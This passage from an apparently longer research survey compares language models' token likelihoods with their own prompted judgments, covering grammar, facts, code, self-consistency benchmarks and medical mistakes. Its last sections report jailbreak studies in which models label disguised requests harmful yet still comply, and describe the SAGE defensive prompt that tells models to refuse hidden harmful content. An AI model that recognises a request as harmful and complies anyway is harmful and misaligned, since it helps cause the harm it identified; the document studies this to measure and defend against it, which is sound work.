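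Song and colleagues then dropped the easy pairs, on which nearly all models gave the same answer, leaving 294. On these, the correlation between a model's ΔDirect and its own ΔMeta never exceeded 0.25. This selection lowers the correlation because it removes pairs where both scores clearly favor the grammatical sentence. Among the OLMo models, the average correlation was about 0.36 on the full set and 0.14 on the selected pairs.

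### Do judgments draw on the model's own likelihoods?

A model's judgments might correlate with its likelihoods for two reasons. The model might have some access to its own likelihoods and base its judgments on them, which would be a form of introspection. Or the judgments and the likelihoods might both reflect the same facts about English, in which case the judgments should match another model's likelihoods just as well.

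To separate these explanations, Song and colleagues correlated each model's judgments with the likelihoods of every model in the study, including its own. If a model's judgments matched its own likelihoods better than those of a very different model, that would prove little, because the two models differ in so many ways. The best comparison is with a nearly identical model. At both 7 and 13 billion parameters, the researchers had versions of OLMo 2 that differed only in the random seed, which set the order of the training data.

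In a second experiment, models chose between two possible last words for a text. The texts were 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from recent news, 1,000 nonsense sentences and 1,000 random sequences of words. The last two sets have no right answer, so a correlation there cannot arise merely because both methods give the right answer. The next table gives the average correlations for the OLMo models, calculated from the paper's regression results.

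| Material | Judgments and the model's own likelihoods | Judgments and other OLMo models' likelihoods |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar, all pairs | 0.363 | 0.362 |
| Grammar, 294 selected pairs | 0.134 | 0.145 |
| Wikipedia | 0.361 | 0.354 |
| News | 0.398 | 0.395 |
| Nonsense sentences | 0.161 | 0.155 |
| Random words | 0.188 | 0.180 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. Across all 21 models, judgments matched the likelihoods of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, but a model's judgments matched its own likelihoods no better than those of similar models. Song and colleagues concluded that the judgments contain information about language, but found no evidence that models have privileged access to their own probabilities.

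Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, stresses that this conclusion rests on a null result. Song and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that larger closed models might behave differently. The comparison with near-twins also makes small effects hard to detect. Suppose that a model's judgments were a noisy report of its own likelihoods, with a correlation of 0.36, and that its twin's likelihoods correlated with its own at 0.95. The judgments would then correlate with the twin's likelihoods at 0.36 × 0.95, or about 0.34. A study could easily miss a difference of 0.02, so Song and colleagues can rule out a large advantage for a model's own likelihoods, but not a small one. They also had no near-twins of the models with 70 billion parameters or more, where prompted judgments were most accurate.

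The finding covers the likelihoods of sentences and single words. It does not cover whether a model can predict its own refusals, which separate experiments have tested.

### Cases where judgments are more accurate

Pasternak's own experiments contradict a conclusion that Hu and Levy's results could suggest, that likelihood is simply the better measure and judgments are a poor copy of it. The experiments concern stress, which can change whether a sentence is true. Suppose Mary gave her teacher and her friend a book each, and gave nobody anything else. Then "Mary only gave her teacher a BOOK" is true, but "Mary only gave her TEACHER a book" is false.

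Pasternak wrote 282 pairs of this kind, each with a context that makes one version better, and marked the stress in eight ways, including capitals, bold and italics. The 17 models came from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families and had 0.6 to 35 billion parameters. Every model assigned the better sentence the higher likelihood more often than chance. Comparing likelihoods was more accurate than prompting in small models, but in several of the larger ones, asking the model to choose between the two sentences was more accurate. Gemma 4 31B chose correctly 95.3% of the time with one wording of the prompt and 91.7% with another, well above its score by likelihood. Asking for a yes-or-no verdict on one sentence at a time was much less accurate.

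Pasternak's explanation is that models seldom put a word in bold or capitals without a reason in the preceding text. Both sentences are therefore unlikely as output, so comparing their likelihoods gives a noisy result. When the sentences are in the prompt, the model doesn't have to produce them, so their odd style matters less.

To test this, Pasternak replaced the usual markers with random strings, as in "$:#book#:$", which a model would be even less likely to write. Accuracy fell for both methods, but more for likelihood. Choice prompts significantly outperformed likelihood in 12 of the 34 combinations of model and prompt, up from 5. Larger models scored slightly above chance when Pasternak removed the contexts, so the pairs were a little easier than intended, but not by enough to explain the results.

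The explanation may extend to harmful text, which safety training also makes models unlikely to produce. Pasternak proposed testing socially unacceptable language and plainly false statements for this reason, but did not do so.

Judgments also outperform likelihoods on obscure facts. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) gave three open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions on who married whom, who wrote a book, which company made a product and which label released a record. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers, had another model label them as right or wrong, and added the correct answer if it was missing. They then scored every answer in three main ways: by its likelihood, by the probability of "True" when the model was asked whether the answer was correct, and by a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activations.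 Across all pairs of one right and one wrong answer, they measured how often each method scored the right answer higher.

One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The scores from Gemma 2 9B were:

| Answer | Correct | Likelihood | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
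| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

Likelihood ranked the right answer above the wrong one in three of the eight pairs, the model's judgment did so in five, and the probe did so in all eight. But a plain yes-or-no judgment would not distinguish BMW from Volvo, because the model would call both correct.

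Judgments ranked answers better than likelihoods did for every model and every type of question, and the probe did better still. On average, the probe's score was 40% higher than that of the best method based on token probabilities. The difference was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, whose judgments were already good.

For 9% of the questions, the model never produced the correct answer in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked it above every wrong answer. Competing wordings can't explain all of these cases, because the figure was still 7.2% when Gekhman and colleagues counted only questions for which no sampled answer was correct in any wording and the standard answer had a likelihood below 0.01. Both percentages are sensitive to labeling errors, since one wrong label can decide whether a question counts.

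Such cases limit what a developer can gain by sampling many answers and selecting the best, because even a good validator cannot select an answer that the generator never produces. When Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to choose among 1,000 samples, accuracy rose to 23.7%, from 21.2% for a single answer at temperature 0. When they added the missing correct answers to the list, it rose to 32.0%.

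*Semantic vs. Structural Signals* (Fedrushkov, He and colleagues, 2026) compared the log-probability of a program, given the task it should perform, with a quality score that a model was asked to assign. On programs written by models, the explicit scores were better at telling right from wrong, especially when the judge was a large model. But the judges failed to distinguish a correct reference solution from a copy with one minimal change that broke it, whereas log-probability consistently separated the two.

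This resembles the results on grammar, where likelihood works well for sentences that are nearly identical and poorly for sentences with different messages. Two model-written programs can differ in length, style and approach, all of which affect likelihood, while a reference solution and its altered copy differ almost only in the error. The reference solutions also come from a public benchmark, so they may have been in the models' training data, which would raise their likelihood for a reason unrelated to correctness.

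### Scoring every candidate answer

Minimal pairs make likelihoods comparable, but a model that judges other people's answers has to handle all kinds of candidates. *RankAlign*, by Rodriguez and colleagues, therefore calculates one correlation between generator and validator log-odds over all the questions and candidate answers in a task. These answers include "mammal" in the poodle example, which ranked only 554th among all the examples by generator score.

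For Gemma-2-2B, the correlation between the two scores was 0.764 on a task about categories and 0.584 on a task about replacing a word in a sentence with a synonym. These figures overstate the agreement, because two scores that are usually high for right answers and low for wrong ones will correlate even if they disagree about everything else. Among right answers alone, the correlations fell to 0.548 and 0.328, and they were lower still for trivia questions (0.194) and for predicting the last word of a passage (0.061). Part of the disagreement may come from rare words, since the scores aren't corrected for word frequency.

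The correlation also depends on how the researcher phrases the prompts, so a generator-validator gap is specific to a model and a pair of prompts. With three other pairs of prompts for the category task, the same untrained model had correlations of 0.780, 0.684 and 0.536.

Rodriguez and colleagues then trained models to reduce the gap. Their main method changes the validator to match the generator, which is the opposite of what FLORA does. It takes two question-answer pairs, *w* and *l*, where the generator gives the answer in *w* a clearly higher likelihood, and minimizes

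−log σ(β × [log *P*("Yes" | *w*) − log *P*("Yes" | *l*)]).

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the training responds to a difference. The loss falls as "Yes" becomes more likely for *w* than for *l*. It doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so if the generator ranks a wrong answer above a right one, training pushes the validator to do the same.

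The next table gives Gemma-2-2B's scores before and after this training. To compute accuracy at rank 100, the researchers count an answer as accepted by the generator if it is among the 100 most probable next tokens, then check whether it is right. The rank score would be 100 if every right answer came first.

| Task | Correlation among right answers | Generator accuracy at rank 100 | Generator rank score |
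|---|---|---|---|
| Categories | 0.548 → 0.875 | 83.7% → 83.8% | 19.4 → 22.1 |
| Word substitution | 0.328 → 0.676 | 77.7% → 51.1% | 17.9 → 0.02 |
| Last word of a passage | 0.061 → 0.600 | 99.3% → 94.8% | 79.0 → 52.9 |
| Trivia | 0.194 → 0.568 | 88.6% → 44.5% | 52.8 → 9.6 |

After training, the correlation rose on every task, and the generator did no worse on categories. On word substitution, however, the generator almost stopped ranking right answers near the top. This is true whether its final rank score was 0.02, as in the paper's table, or 0.2, as in its text. The validator became slightly better at separating right from wrong substitutes. On trivia, both the generator and the validator got worse. The validator accepted 63.7% of right answers before training and 39.8% afterwards.

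The training adjusts only the probability of "Yes", but the generator and the validator are the same network, so training the validator can also change the generator's outputs. Generator accuracy did not fall in every case; Llama models with three billion parameters kept roughly their original accuracy on trivia and last words.

Training in the other direction, from validator to generator, harmed word substitution less but lowered its correlation from 0.584 to 0.471. The benefits also did not always carry over to new tasks. Gemma models trained on categories became more consistent on word substitution and trivia, but training on trivia reduced the correlation on categories by 0.203. A developer who reports only that a model became more consistent leaves out whether its answers, its judgments or both got worse.

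### Which score is the model's "real" view?

Hu and Levy suggest treating string probabilities as a model's competence, meaning what it has learned, and its answers to prompts as performance, which can fall short for reasons unrelated to what it has learned. They also discuss an objection by the linguist Roni Katzir, who argues that a model's mistakes are failures of competence because extra time doesn't help a model, whereas people who misread a sentence can recover if they have more time. Hu and Levy note that examples in the prompt, or written reasoning before the answer, can correct a model's mistakes, which fits their view that the model already had the information.

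Pasternak rejects the assumption that one score must be the true one. A language model has to interpret the text it receives and produce a continuation, and it may use different knowledge for each. On this account, prompts measure something like comprehension and likelihoods something like production, so neither can substitute for the other. Gekhman and colleagues' probe makes it even harder to treat either score as the true one, because it extracted information that appeared in neither the likelihoods nor the judgments.

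Item-by-item comparisons cannot show why a model's likelihoods and explicit judgments disagree. A correlation of 0.3 could arise because both draw on the same knowledge but the judgments express it badly, because they draw on separate bodies of knowledge, or because likelihood also reflects style and frequency. When a task has right answers, researchers can still test which score is more accurate for that task. But people often disagree about whether a reply is acceptable, and in those cases the result depends on whose standard the researchers use.

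The method also requires access to token probabilities. Hu and Levy left out ChatGPT and GPT-4 in 2023 because OpenAI did not provide token probabilities for chat models, and Song and colleagues used only open-weight models for the same reason. The largest model Song and colleagues used, Llama 3.1 405B, dates from 2024, and the models in Pasternak's 2026 study had at most 35 billion parameters. Token probabilities are mostly unavailable for leading closed models, so researchers have to let these models write answers and then ask them to judge their own answers.

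## Studies in which a model judges its own sampled answers

If researchers only ask a model whether its own answers are right, a model that always says yes gets a perfect consistency score. Li and colleagues designed their 2023 benchmark, the source of the 7+8 example, to prevent this.

### Two ways to stop a model from passing by always saying yes

Li and colleagues define generator-validator consistency as the share of cases where the validator's verdict matches what the generator was asked to do. They add randomness at one of two points so that the validator can't succeed without using the answer.

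In some tasks, the generator prompt asks for a correct answer in about half the cases, chosen at random, and for an incorrect answer in the rest. A case counts as consistent only if the validator accepts an answer that was requested to be correct or rejects one that was requested to be incorrect. A model that always accepts therefore scores about 50%.

The other tasks present two options in random order. For example, after the model has rewritten a sentence to be funnier, the validator sees the original and the rewrite as A and B, in either order, and has to choose the funnier one, so a model that always picks A also scores about 50%.

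The table shows the six tasks and the June 2023 results. Alpaca-30B was an open model with 30 billion parameters. All three models are now obsolete.

| Task | Generator | Validator | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Alpaca-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Gives a right and a wrong answer to a sum | Says whether an answer is right | 67.7% | 75.6% | 53.9% |
| Arithmetic with planning | Changes one number in 4 × 19 + 3 × 11 = 109 so that the result is, or is not, 52 | Says whether the new equation is right | 66.0% | 62.0% | 50.2% |
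| Conflicting instructions | Writes as a persona whose beliefs conflict with the assigned topic | Says which of two personas more likely wrote the text | 79.6% | 52.0% | 49.0% |
| Trivia | Gives a correct and a misleading answer | Picks the correct one | 89.6% | 95.3% | 79.9% |
| Style | Rewrites a sentence in a given style | Picks the text with more of that style | 92.6% | 94.3% | 74.6% |
| Harmful questions | Gives a harmless or a harmful reply | Says whether the reply is harmful | – | – | 51.6% |
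| Average | | | 79.1% | 75.8% | 59.9% |

The averages for the GPT models cover five tasks. On the same five, Alpaca's average is 61.5%.

A low score doesn't show whether the generator or the validator failed. In one example, the prompt told the model to write about the benefits of the Second Amendment as an advocate of gun control. The generator didn't adopt the persona and wrote that the right to bear arms is critical. The validator reasonably attributed the text to a supporter of the amendment, but the case counted as inconsistent.

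### Why refusals defeat the harmful-questions test

In the harmful-questions task, some prompts ask for a harmless reply and others for a harmful one. Alpaca-30B scored 51.6%, barely above chance. Li and colleagues left out the GPT models because they answered every input with the same reply, something like "I am a helpful AI agent".

Leaving them out was reasonable, because refusals make the score misleading. A model that recognizes harm perfectly but refuses every request for a harmful reply would produce only harmless replies, and its validator would correctly label them harmless. That label counts as consistent when the request was for a harmless reply and as inconsistent when it was for a harmful one, so the model would score 50%, the same as one that guesses. If it refused only a share *q* of the harmful requests, it would score 1 − *q*/2. For example, refusing 90% of them would give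 a score of 55%. Safety training can therefore lower the score without making the model's judgment worse.

The same problem may have affected Alpaca. Its validator was 85.7% accurate on this task, so its judgments were not random. If the generator often wrote harmless replies when the prompt asked for harmful ones, the consistency score would be near 50% even with an accurate validator. The published averages don't show how often this happened, but the 51.6% consistency score is not evidence that Alpaca failed to recognize harm.

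A researcher could avoid the problem by supplying harmful texts instead of asking the model to write them. That would test the validator fairly but would not compare the model's verdicts with its own output.

### Consistency fine-tuning

Li and colleagues also used agreement to select training data. They collected a model's answers and verdicts, discarded the inconsistent cases, and trained the model to give the remaining answers and verdicts a higher likelihood. The trained model then produced a larger set of consistent cases, which they used to train the original model again. The method needs no human labels. For comparison, they trained a model on all the cases, consistent or not.

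The next table gives the results for Alpaca-30B. GPT-4 graded the generator's replies to harmful questions.

| | Average consistency, six tasks | Harmful questions: consistency | Harmful questions: validator accuracy | Harmful questions: generator quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 65.1% | 51.6% | 85.7% | 75.4% |
| Training on all cases | 63.4% | 53.5% | 91.4% | 75.2% |
| Consistent cases, round 1 | 85.9% | 79.7% | 96.2% | 86.6% |
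| Round 2 | 93.0% | 82.0% | 96.4% | 87.3% |
| Round 3 | 94.1% | 82.8% | 96.7% | 83.7% |

The average before training is higher than the 59.9% reported above, mainly because the model could now write out its steps in the two arithmetic tasks. Training on all cases did not raise average consistency, so the gain came from the filter. Li and colleagues argue that an answer is more likely to be right when the generator and validator agree. In the trivia task, accuracy was 10% higher among consistent cases than among inconsistent ones.

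Part of the gain carried over to new topics. After training on harmful questions about topics such as race and the law, consistency on others, such as the economy and the environment, rose from 75.3% to 89.9%. The untrained model had scored 51.6% in the main test, so the score depends heavily on the choice of questions.

Greater consistency did not always mean better answers. Between the second and third rounds, average consistency rose by about one point, while the generator's average score across the six tasks fell from 77.5% to 73.9%. Most of the fall came from arithmetic with planning.

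For harmful questions, the filter counts a case as consistent if the model writes a harmful reply on request and then correctly labels it harmful. Training on such cases makes harmful replies to those prompts more likely. The rise to 82.8% therefore does not show that the model became safer, and it may partly reflect a greater tendency to write harmful text when told to.

Results were weaker for Alpaca-7B. Training on only the consistent cases raised its consistency on harmful questions from 58.1% to 71.2%, but its validator reached 85.1% accuracy, compared with 89.9% after training on all cases. On style, consistency rose from 60.7% to 82.2%, while the generator's score fell from 61.2% to 59.8%. Li and colleagues suggest that a small model makes so many mistakes that even its consistent cases are poor training data.

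A later test was also discouraging. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez et al.) applied a variant of the method to Gemma-2-2B, and the correlation between generator and validator scores fell from 0.764 to 0.730 on categories and from 0.584 to 0.550 on word substitution. Either the smaller model or the stricter measure could explain why these results differ from those for Alpaca-30B.

### Writing well without judging well

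Li and colleagues treat disagreement as a fault that training can repair. West and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, attribute it to how models learn. People usually have to understand a subject before they can write about it like an expert, whereas a model learns to reproduce expert text directly. West and colleagues therefore predicted that if a person and a model wrote equally good answers, the person would do much better on tests of understanding.

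"The Generative AI Paradox" first tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 sets of language tasks, including dialogue, summaries and common-sense questions. The models wrote answers, which crowd workers graded, and separately tried to pick the right answer from a list. In 10 of the 13 sets, at least one model beat people at writing answers but did worse than people at choosing them. In seven sets, both models did.

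The gap grew when the wrong options were harder to spot. GPT-4 always picked the right summary of a news article when the wrong ones came from unrelated articles, but only 19% of the time when they contained subtle errors, about the same as guessing among five options. However, people had written the right summaries, while GPT-4 had written the subtly wrong ones from source text in which the researchers had swapped names or other details. Crowd workers often preferred GPT-4's writing to that of people. GPT-4 may have shared this preference, so its low score could reflect that as well as a failure to notice errors.

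In the second test, a model wrote a passage and then answered multiple-choice questions about it. Both models often made mistakes, and people answered more accurately about the same passages. West and colleagues assumed that people would do even better on passages they had written themselves, but did not test this. Some of the mistakes in their separate set of examples are also debatable. In a story by GPT-4, three friends spend years saving money and "sketching designs" before one of them, Bob, sketches their house. GPT-4 said that Bob sketched it once. West and colleagues marked this wrong because of the earlier designs, but the story doesn't say that Bob drew those.

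The comparison between writing and choosing is also weak because many replies can be acceptable when a model writes freely, but only one option is right when it chooses from a list. A model can therefore score higher at writing simply because that test is more lenient. Also, models in the first test mostly judge other people's answers, so a poor result does not show that a model disagrees with itself.

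West and colleagues also found an exception to the pattern when they asked GPT-4 for text that met exact constraints, such as a ten-word sentence with "soft" as the third word, "beach" as the seventh and "math" as the tenth. GPT-4 was often better at checking whether its text met the constraints than at meeting them. Subtle errors in a summary are easy to make and hard to detect, but precise rules like these are easier to check than to follow.

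Later studies found that either the answer or the judgment can be wrong when the two disagree. *The Generative AI Paradox on Evaluation* (2024) describes GPT-4 answering a question correctly and then misjudging that answer. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the reverse, in which GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, produced a word that did not rhyme, and then recognized that it did not. Across 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, the seven models tested gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it still failed 40% of the time when asked to write an example of it, and misclassified a little over a quarter of the examples it was shown.

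Showing a model the reasoning behind an answer can also change its verdict. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), models judged answers immediately after writing them. Their verdicts were similar to those the same models gave as outside judges who could see the reasoning, and clearly different from verdicts given without it. Visible reasoning seems to have misled the judges whether or not they had written it. Results from a validator that sees only the final answer may therefore not apply to an assistant that reviews its work in the same conversation.

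### Self-consistency and medical mistakes in newer models

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tested whether a model is reliable if its verdicts usually match its answers, as a developer might assume. The study covered ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Newer models have since replaced all of them.

Each test starts from a benchmark question. The model names the concept behind the question, such as Bayes' rule, then produces something with a specified property and judges whether it has that property. There are 12 tests:

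- In two, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that a different option becomes correct, for example "none of the above", and then has to choose that option.
- In four, it writes an answer with an explanation that is deliberately correct, wrong or incomplete, and then says whether the result fits that description.
- In six, it gives examples, non-examples or properties of the concept and then judges them.

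The study covered 3,951 cases and 491 concepts. Because guessing succeeds more often on some tests than on others, Mancoridis and Hitzig converted each agreement rate into (agreement − chance) / (1 − chance), so a score of 0 means agreement at chance level. On a yes-or-no test, where chance is 50%, 80% agreement becomes 0.6.

Models scored highest on average (0.91) when judging lists in which they had deliberately included a wrong attribute, and lowest (−0.08) when judging whether their deliberately incomplete explanations were incomplete. Scores also varied widely between models. When asked whether all the examples they had listed of a concept were valid, GPT-5.1 scored 0.88 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.48, meaning Claude accepted only about a quarter of its own lists.

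These differences may partly reflect how readily a model says yes. In all ten yes-or-no tests, "yes" is the consistent answer, so a model that always said yes would score perfectly. Li and colleagues had removed this flaw by randomizing. The correction for chance does not help, because it assumes an uninformed model says yes half the time. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that more work is needed to separate consistency from a tendency to agree.

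Refusals were a problem in this study too. GPT-5.2, for example, declined to write a deliberately wrong explanation of how often a 56-year-old should exercise. The researchers excluded such refusals, which made up 7.6% of the cases that reached that stage. They also excluded multiple-choice questions that a model had initially answered incorrectly. The scores therefore cover only cases in which the model complied, and mostly questions it could answer.

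For the medical analysis, the researchers used 215 mistakes that clinicians had confirmed in AI replies to patients. In one, a patient with heart disease reported chest tightness, and the model focused on anxiety instead of giving urgent safety instructions. For each model and each of 49 medical concepts, Mancoridis and Hitzig calculated the share of related mistakes that the model repeated in similar scenarios. They then fitted the equation

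log-odds of repeating a mistake = β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>1</sub> × accuracy + β<sub>2</sub> × self-consistency,

where accuracy is the model's score on medical exam questions about the same concept. The estimate of β<sub>2</sub> was 1.116, so more consistent models repeated more mistakes. The standard deviation of self-consistency was 0.21, and an increase of that size multiplies the odds of repeating a mistake by about 1.26. A model that repeated 50% of the mistakes would then be expected to repeat about 56%.

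The evidence for this link is weak. The 440 combinations of model and concept come from only about nine models, because Gemini 3 Pro became unavailable during the study. When the researchers allowed for correlated errors within each model as well as within each concept, the *p*-value was 0.036. When they compared concepts within the same model, β<sub>2</sub> fell to 0.147 and was no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.66). Other differences between the models, such as how readily they answer yes, could therefore explain the result.

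The result also depends heavily on the test with incomplete explanations. Without that test, β<sub>2</sub> drops to 0.617 and the *p*-value rises to 0.24. Mancoridis and Hitzig connect the test with medical advice that omits warnings or next steps. But a model scores well on it by recognizing that its explanation is incomplete, so one would expect high scorers to omit less. One possible reason is that a thorough model, told to leave something out, writes a complete explanation anyway and correctly says that it is complete. The test counts this as inconsistent, although thoroughness would help the model avoid omissions in medical advice. The study, which OpenAI partly funded, did not test this possibility.

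The results are a good reason not to treat self-consistency as proof of reliability, but they don't show that consistency causes mistakes. Research by Tan and colleagues, cited in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026), also supports the first point. Methods that look for inconsistency did worse than chance at detecting errors that a model repeats every time it answers a question.

### Do better judges write better replies?

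A developer choosing between models may care more about whether the best judge is also the best writer than about whether each model agrees with itself. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025) compared 15 models in both roles, using GPT-4o's preferences as the standard. It ranked the models as writers by how often GPT-4o preferred their replies to those of an older GPT-4 model, and as judges by how often they agreed with GPT-4o about which of two replies was better.

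The two rankings were very similar, with a rank correlation of 0.839 on 805 mostly open-ended instructions and 0.971 on 500 more technical ones (1 means an identical order). GPT-4o changed its preference on more than half of the pairs when the order of the replies was reversed, and these figures exclude those pairs. Including them lowers the correlations to 0.743 and 0.793.

This correlation across models does not contradict the evidence that individual models disagree with themselves. Suppose that three models write good replies 60%, 70% and 80% of the time, and that their verdicts are right 55%, 65% and 75% of the time. The two rankings match perfectly, yet each model could still reject many of its own good replies. Some of the correlation may come from model size, since the study included both small models and large ones such as Qwen 2.5 72B, and larger models tend to be better at both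 tasks. Using GPT-4o as the standard for both rankings may have raised the correlation further, since a model with preferences similar to GPT-4o's would rank high on both.

Liu and colleagues turned the judging task into a benchmark called AlignEval and compared its ranking of 23 models with one based on user votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare replies. The correlation was 0.856 with GPT-4o as the standard and 0.885 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. IFEval, the set of instructions with checkable constraints, reached 0.919 alone, and combining it with either version of AlignEval raised this only to 0.946. The choice of standard also affected the order, with an earlier GPT-4o second in the GPT-4o version and Claude 3.5 Sonnet first in the Claude version.

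The benchmark is also easy to game because, as Liu and colleagues point out, a developer could train a model to judge well without improving its replies. They use "alignment" to mean following instructions and being helpful in general, so their results give little indication of whether a model that judges harmful requests well will also refuse them.

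## Studies in which a model calls a request harmful and still complies

To find out whether a model acts on its own judgment of a request, researchers compare its verdict on the request with its reply, which another model or a person checks for harm. Every harmful request then falls into one of four cells:

| | Safe reply | Harmful reply |
|---|---|---|
| Model judges the request harmful | It recognizes the harm and withholds help | It recognizes the harm and complies |
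| Model judges the request harmless | It misses the harm but gives no harmful help | It misses the harm and complies |

A model is most clearly inconsistent when it recognizes that a request is harmful and still complies. If it misses the harm and complies, it is unsafe but consistent. A safe reply from a model that missed the harm is harder to classify. The model may have refused without showing that it understood why. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, calls this a "blind" refusal. Or the model may have misread the request as harmless and given a harmless answer, so that its verdict and reply agree.

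*SDGO* (Ding, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measures inconsistency with a "safety gap", which is the share of requests where the model recognizes the harm but complies, plus the share where it misses the harm but replies safely. This measure works only for harmful requests, because it would also count a model as inconsistent for correctly judging a question harmless and answering it helpfully.

### Recognition without refusal

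*Why Not Act on What You Know?* (Ding, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) tested five open-weight models from 2024 on 500 jailbreaks, which are harmful requests disguised to get past safety training. Each model judged the requests and, separately, replied to them. A GPT model then judged whether the replies were harmful.

| Model | Judged harmful, safe reply | Judged harmful, harmful reply | Judged harmless, safe reply | Judged harmless, harmful reply |
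|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.2% | 26.4% | 12.6% | 20.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 34.4% | 57.2% | 0.6% | 7.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 36.2% | 62.6% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.4% | 78.6% | 2.2% | 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 21.0% | 79.0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5 7B recognized 84% of the requests as harmful but resisted only about 8% of them. A model that recognized more of the requests did not always reply more safely. Llama 3.1 70B recognized 92% and gave safe replies only 35% of the time, while the 8B version recognized 67% and gave safe replies 53% of the time.

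The full table also shows whether a model's verdict predicts its reply. Llama 3.1 8B replied safely to 60% of the requests it judged harmful and to 38% of those it judged harmless, so its verdicts and replies were related. Qwen2.5 7B replied safely to 27 of the 420 requests it judged harmful (6%) and to 11 of the 80 it judged harmless (14%). Eleven is a small number of cases, but the comparison provides no evidence that recognizing harm made Qwen more careful.

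Ding, Sun and colleagues tested seven models, these five plus GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, and report the same pattern in almost all of them. They highlight Qwen2.5 72B, which recognized 100% of the requests as harmful and withstood 21%. The earlier paper reports identical figures, has the same lead author and used the same kind and number of requests, so this result is not an independent replication. The researchers also chose this kind of disguise partly because it often succeeds, so the rates measure how vulnerable the models were to one effective attack, not how often they comply with harmful requests in general.

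### The missing harmless requests

All 500 requests were harmful, so a judge that labels everything harmful would score 100%. Qwen2.5 72B's perfect score could mean that it recognizes harmful requests very well, or that it labels any request in this kind of disguise harmful.

A fair control would put harmless requests into the same disguises. The model's 100% score on the harmful requests would show real recognition if it labeled only, say, 5% of the harmless ones harmful, but at 95% it would mostly be reacting to the disguise. Neither paper reports this test. Ding, Sun and colleagues used disguised harmless requests in training, but their safety tests contained only harmful requests. Their test of over-refusal used harmless requests without a disguise.

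Another limit is that the models judged the requests but not their own replies. An outside judge decided that the replies were harmful, and the model might have disagreed, for example because it had left out the most dangerous details. The results therefore show that models help with requests they label harmful, but not that they write text they would themselves reject.

### SAGE: judging before answering

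Ding, Kuang and colleagues tried to close the gap with a prompt called SAGE (Self-Aware Guard Enhancement), which they place before every request. It tells the model to check for harmful content that is open, implied, or hidden inside a task that looks innocent. If the model finds any, it must refuse and explain why. Otherwise it should help. The model does this in a single reply and doesn't have to write out its checks.

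Across seven kinds of jailbreak, SAGE cut the average attack success rate from 74% to 5% for Gemma 2 9B, from 67% to 1% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 57% to 1% for Llama 3.1 8B. An attack counted as successful if the reply contained no phrase from a list of stock refusals, such as "I cannot". The researchers also had GPT-4o rate the harm in each reply from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). Without SAGE, the three models' average ratings were between 3.2 and 4.0, and with it they were all below 1.3.

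Attack success rates and harm ratings support different conclusions about which part of the prompt makes Gemma's replies safe. When the researchers kept the checks but removed the rule about how to respond, the attack success rate on two kinds of jailbreak rose from 0% to 87%. They took this as evidence that recognizing a harmful request does not by itself lead to a safe reply. However, the average harm rating was 2.05, far below the 4.45 for Gemma with no defense. On one of the two jailbreaks, 86% of attacks counted as successful but the average harm rating was only 1.16, so most of those replies must have been nearly harmless text without a stock refusal phrase. Asking for a judgment therefore helped even without the rule, though less than the full prompt did.

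SAGE had little effect on ability. Qwen's score stayed at 93% on school mathematics and went from 72% to 71% on exam questions in many subjects. GPT-4o's average rating of Qwen's general replies fell from 4.58 to 4.39 out of 5. None of these tests measures how often a model refuses harmless requests that look suspicious, so SAGE's effect on over-refusal is unknown.

Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, found a similar benefit when they told six older models to check 94 hateful passages for safety before translating them. Five of the models produced harmful translations less than 5% of the time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate fell from 100% to 27.7%. Each model's verdict matched its action in more than 93.5% of cases. Models were therefore much more consistent when they judged and acted in the same reply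 than in separate prompts. However, all the passages were harmful, so a model that flagged and refused everything would have matched perfectly.

Ding, Kuang and colleagues also looked for the cause of the gap inside the models. They took each model's internal activations at the last token of a prompt, reduced them to two dimensions and drew a line between ordinary harmful and harmless requests. Disguising a harmful request moved it toward the harmless side, and adding an instruction to judge its safety moved it back. They also estimated each token's influence by deleting it and measuring the effect on the output. For Gemma and Qwen, the share of the original harmful request's words that were among the 15 most influential tokens rose from 16% when the models replied directly to 33% when they judged the request. For Llama, it rose from 21% to 30%.

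These findings describe the gap more than they explain it. An instruction to look for harm should make harmful words more influential in any model that follows it. The researchers also don't report testing whether the instruction shifts disguised harmless requests in the same direction, as it might. They did not alter the activations to see whether the replies changed. Later studies have done this to separate a model's internal traces of harmfulness from those of refusal.

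### SDGO: training on the model's own verdicts

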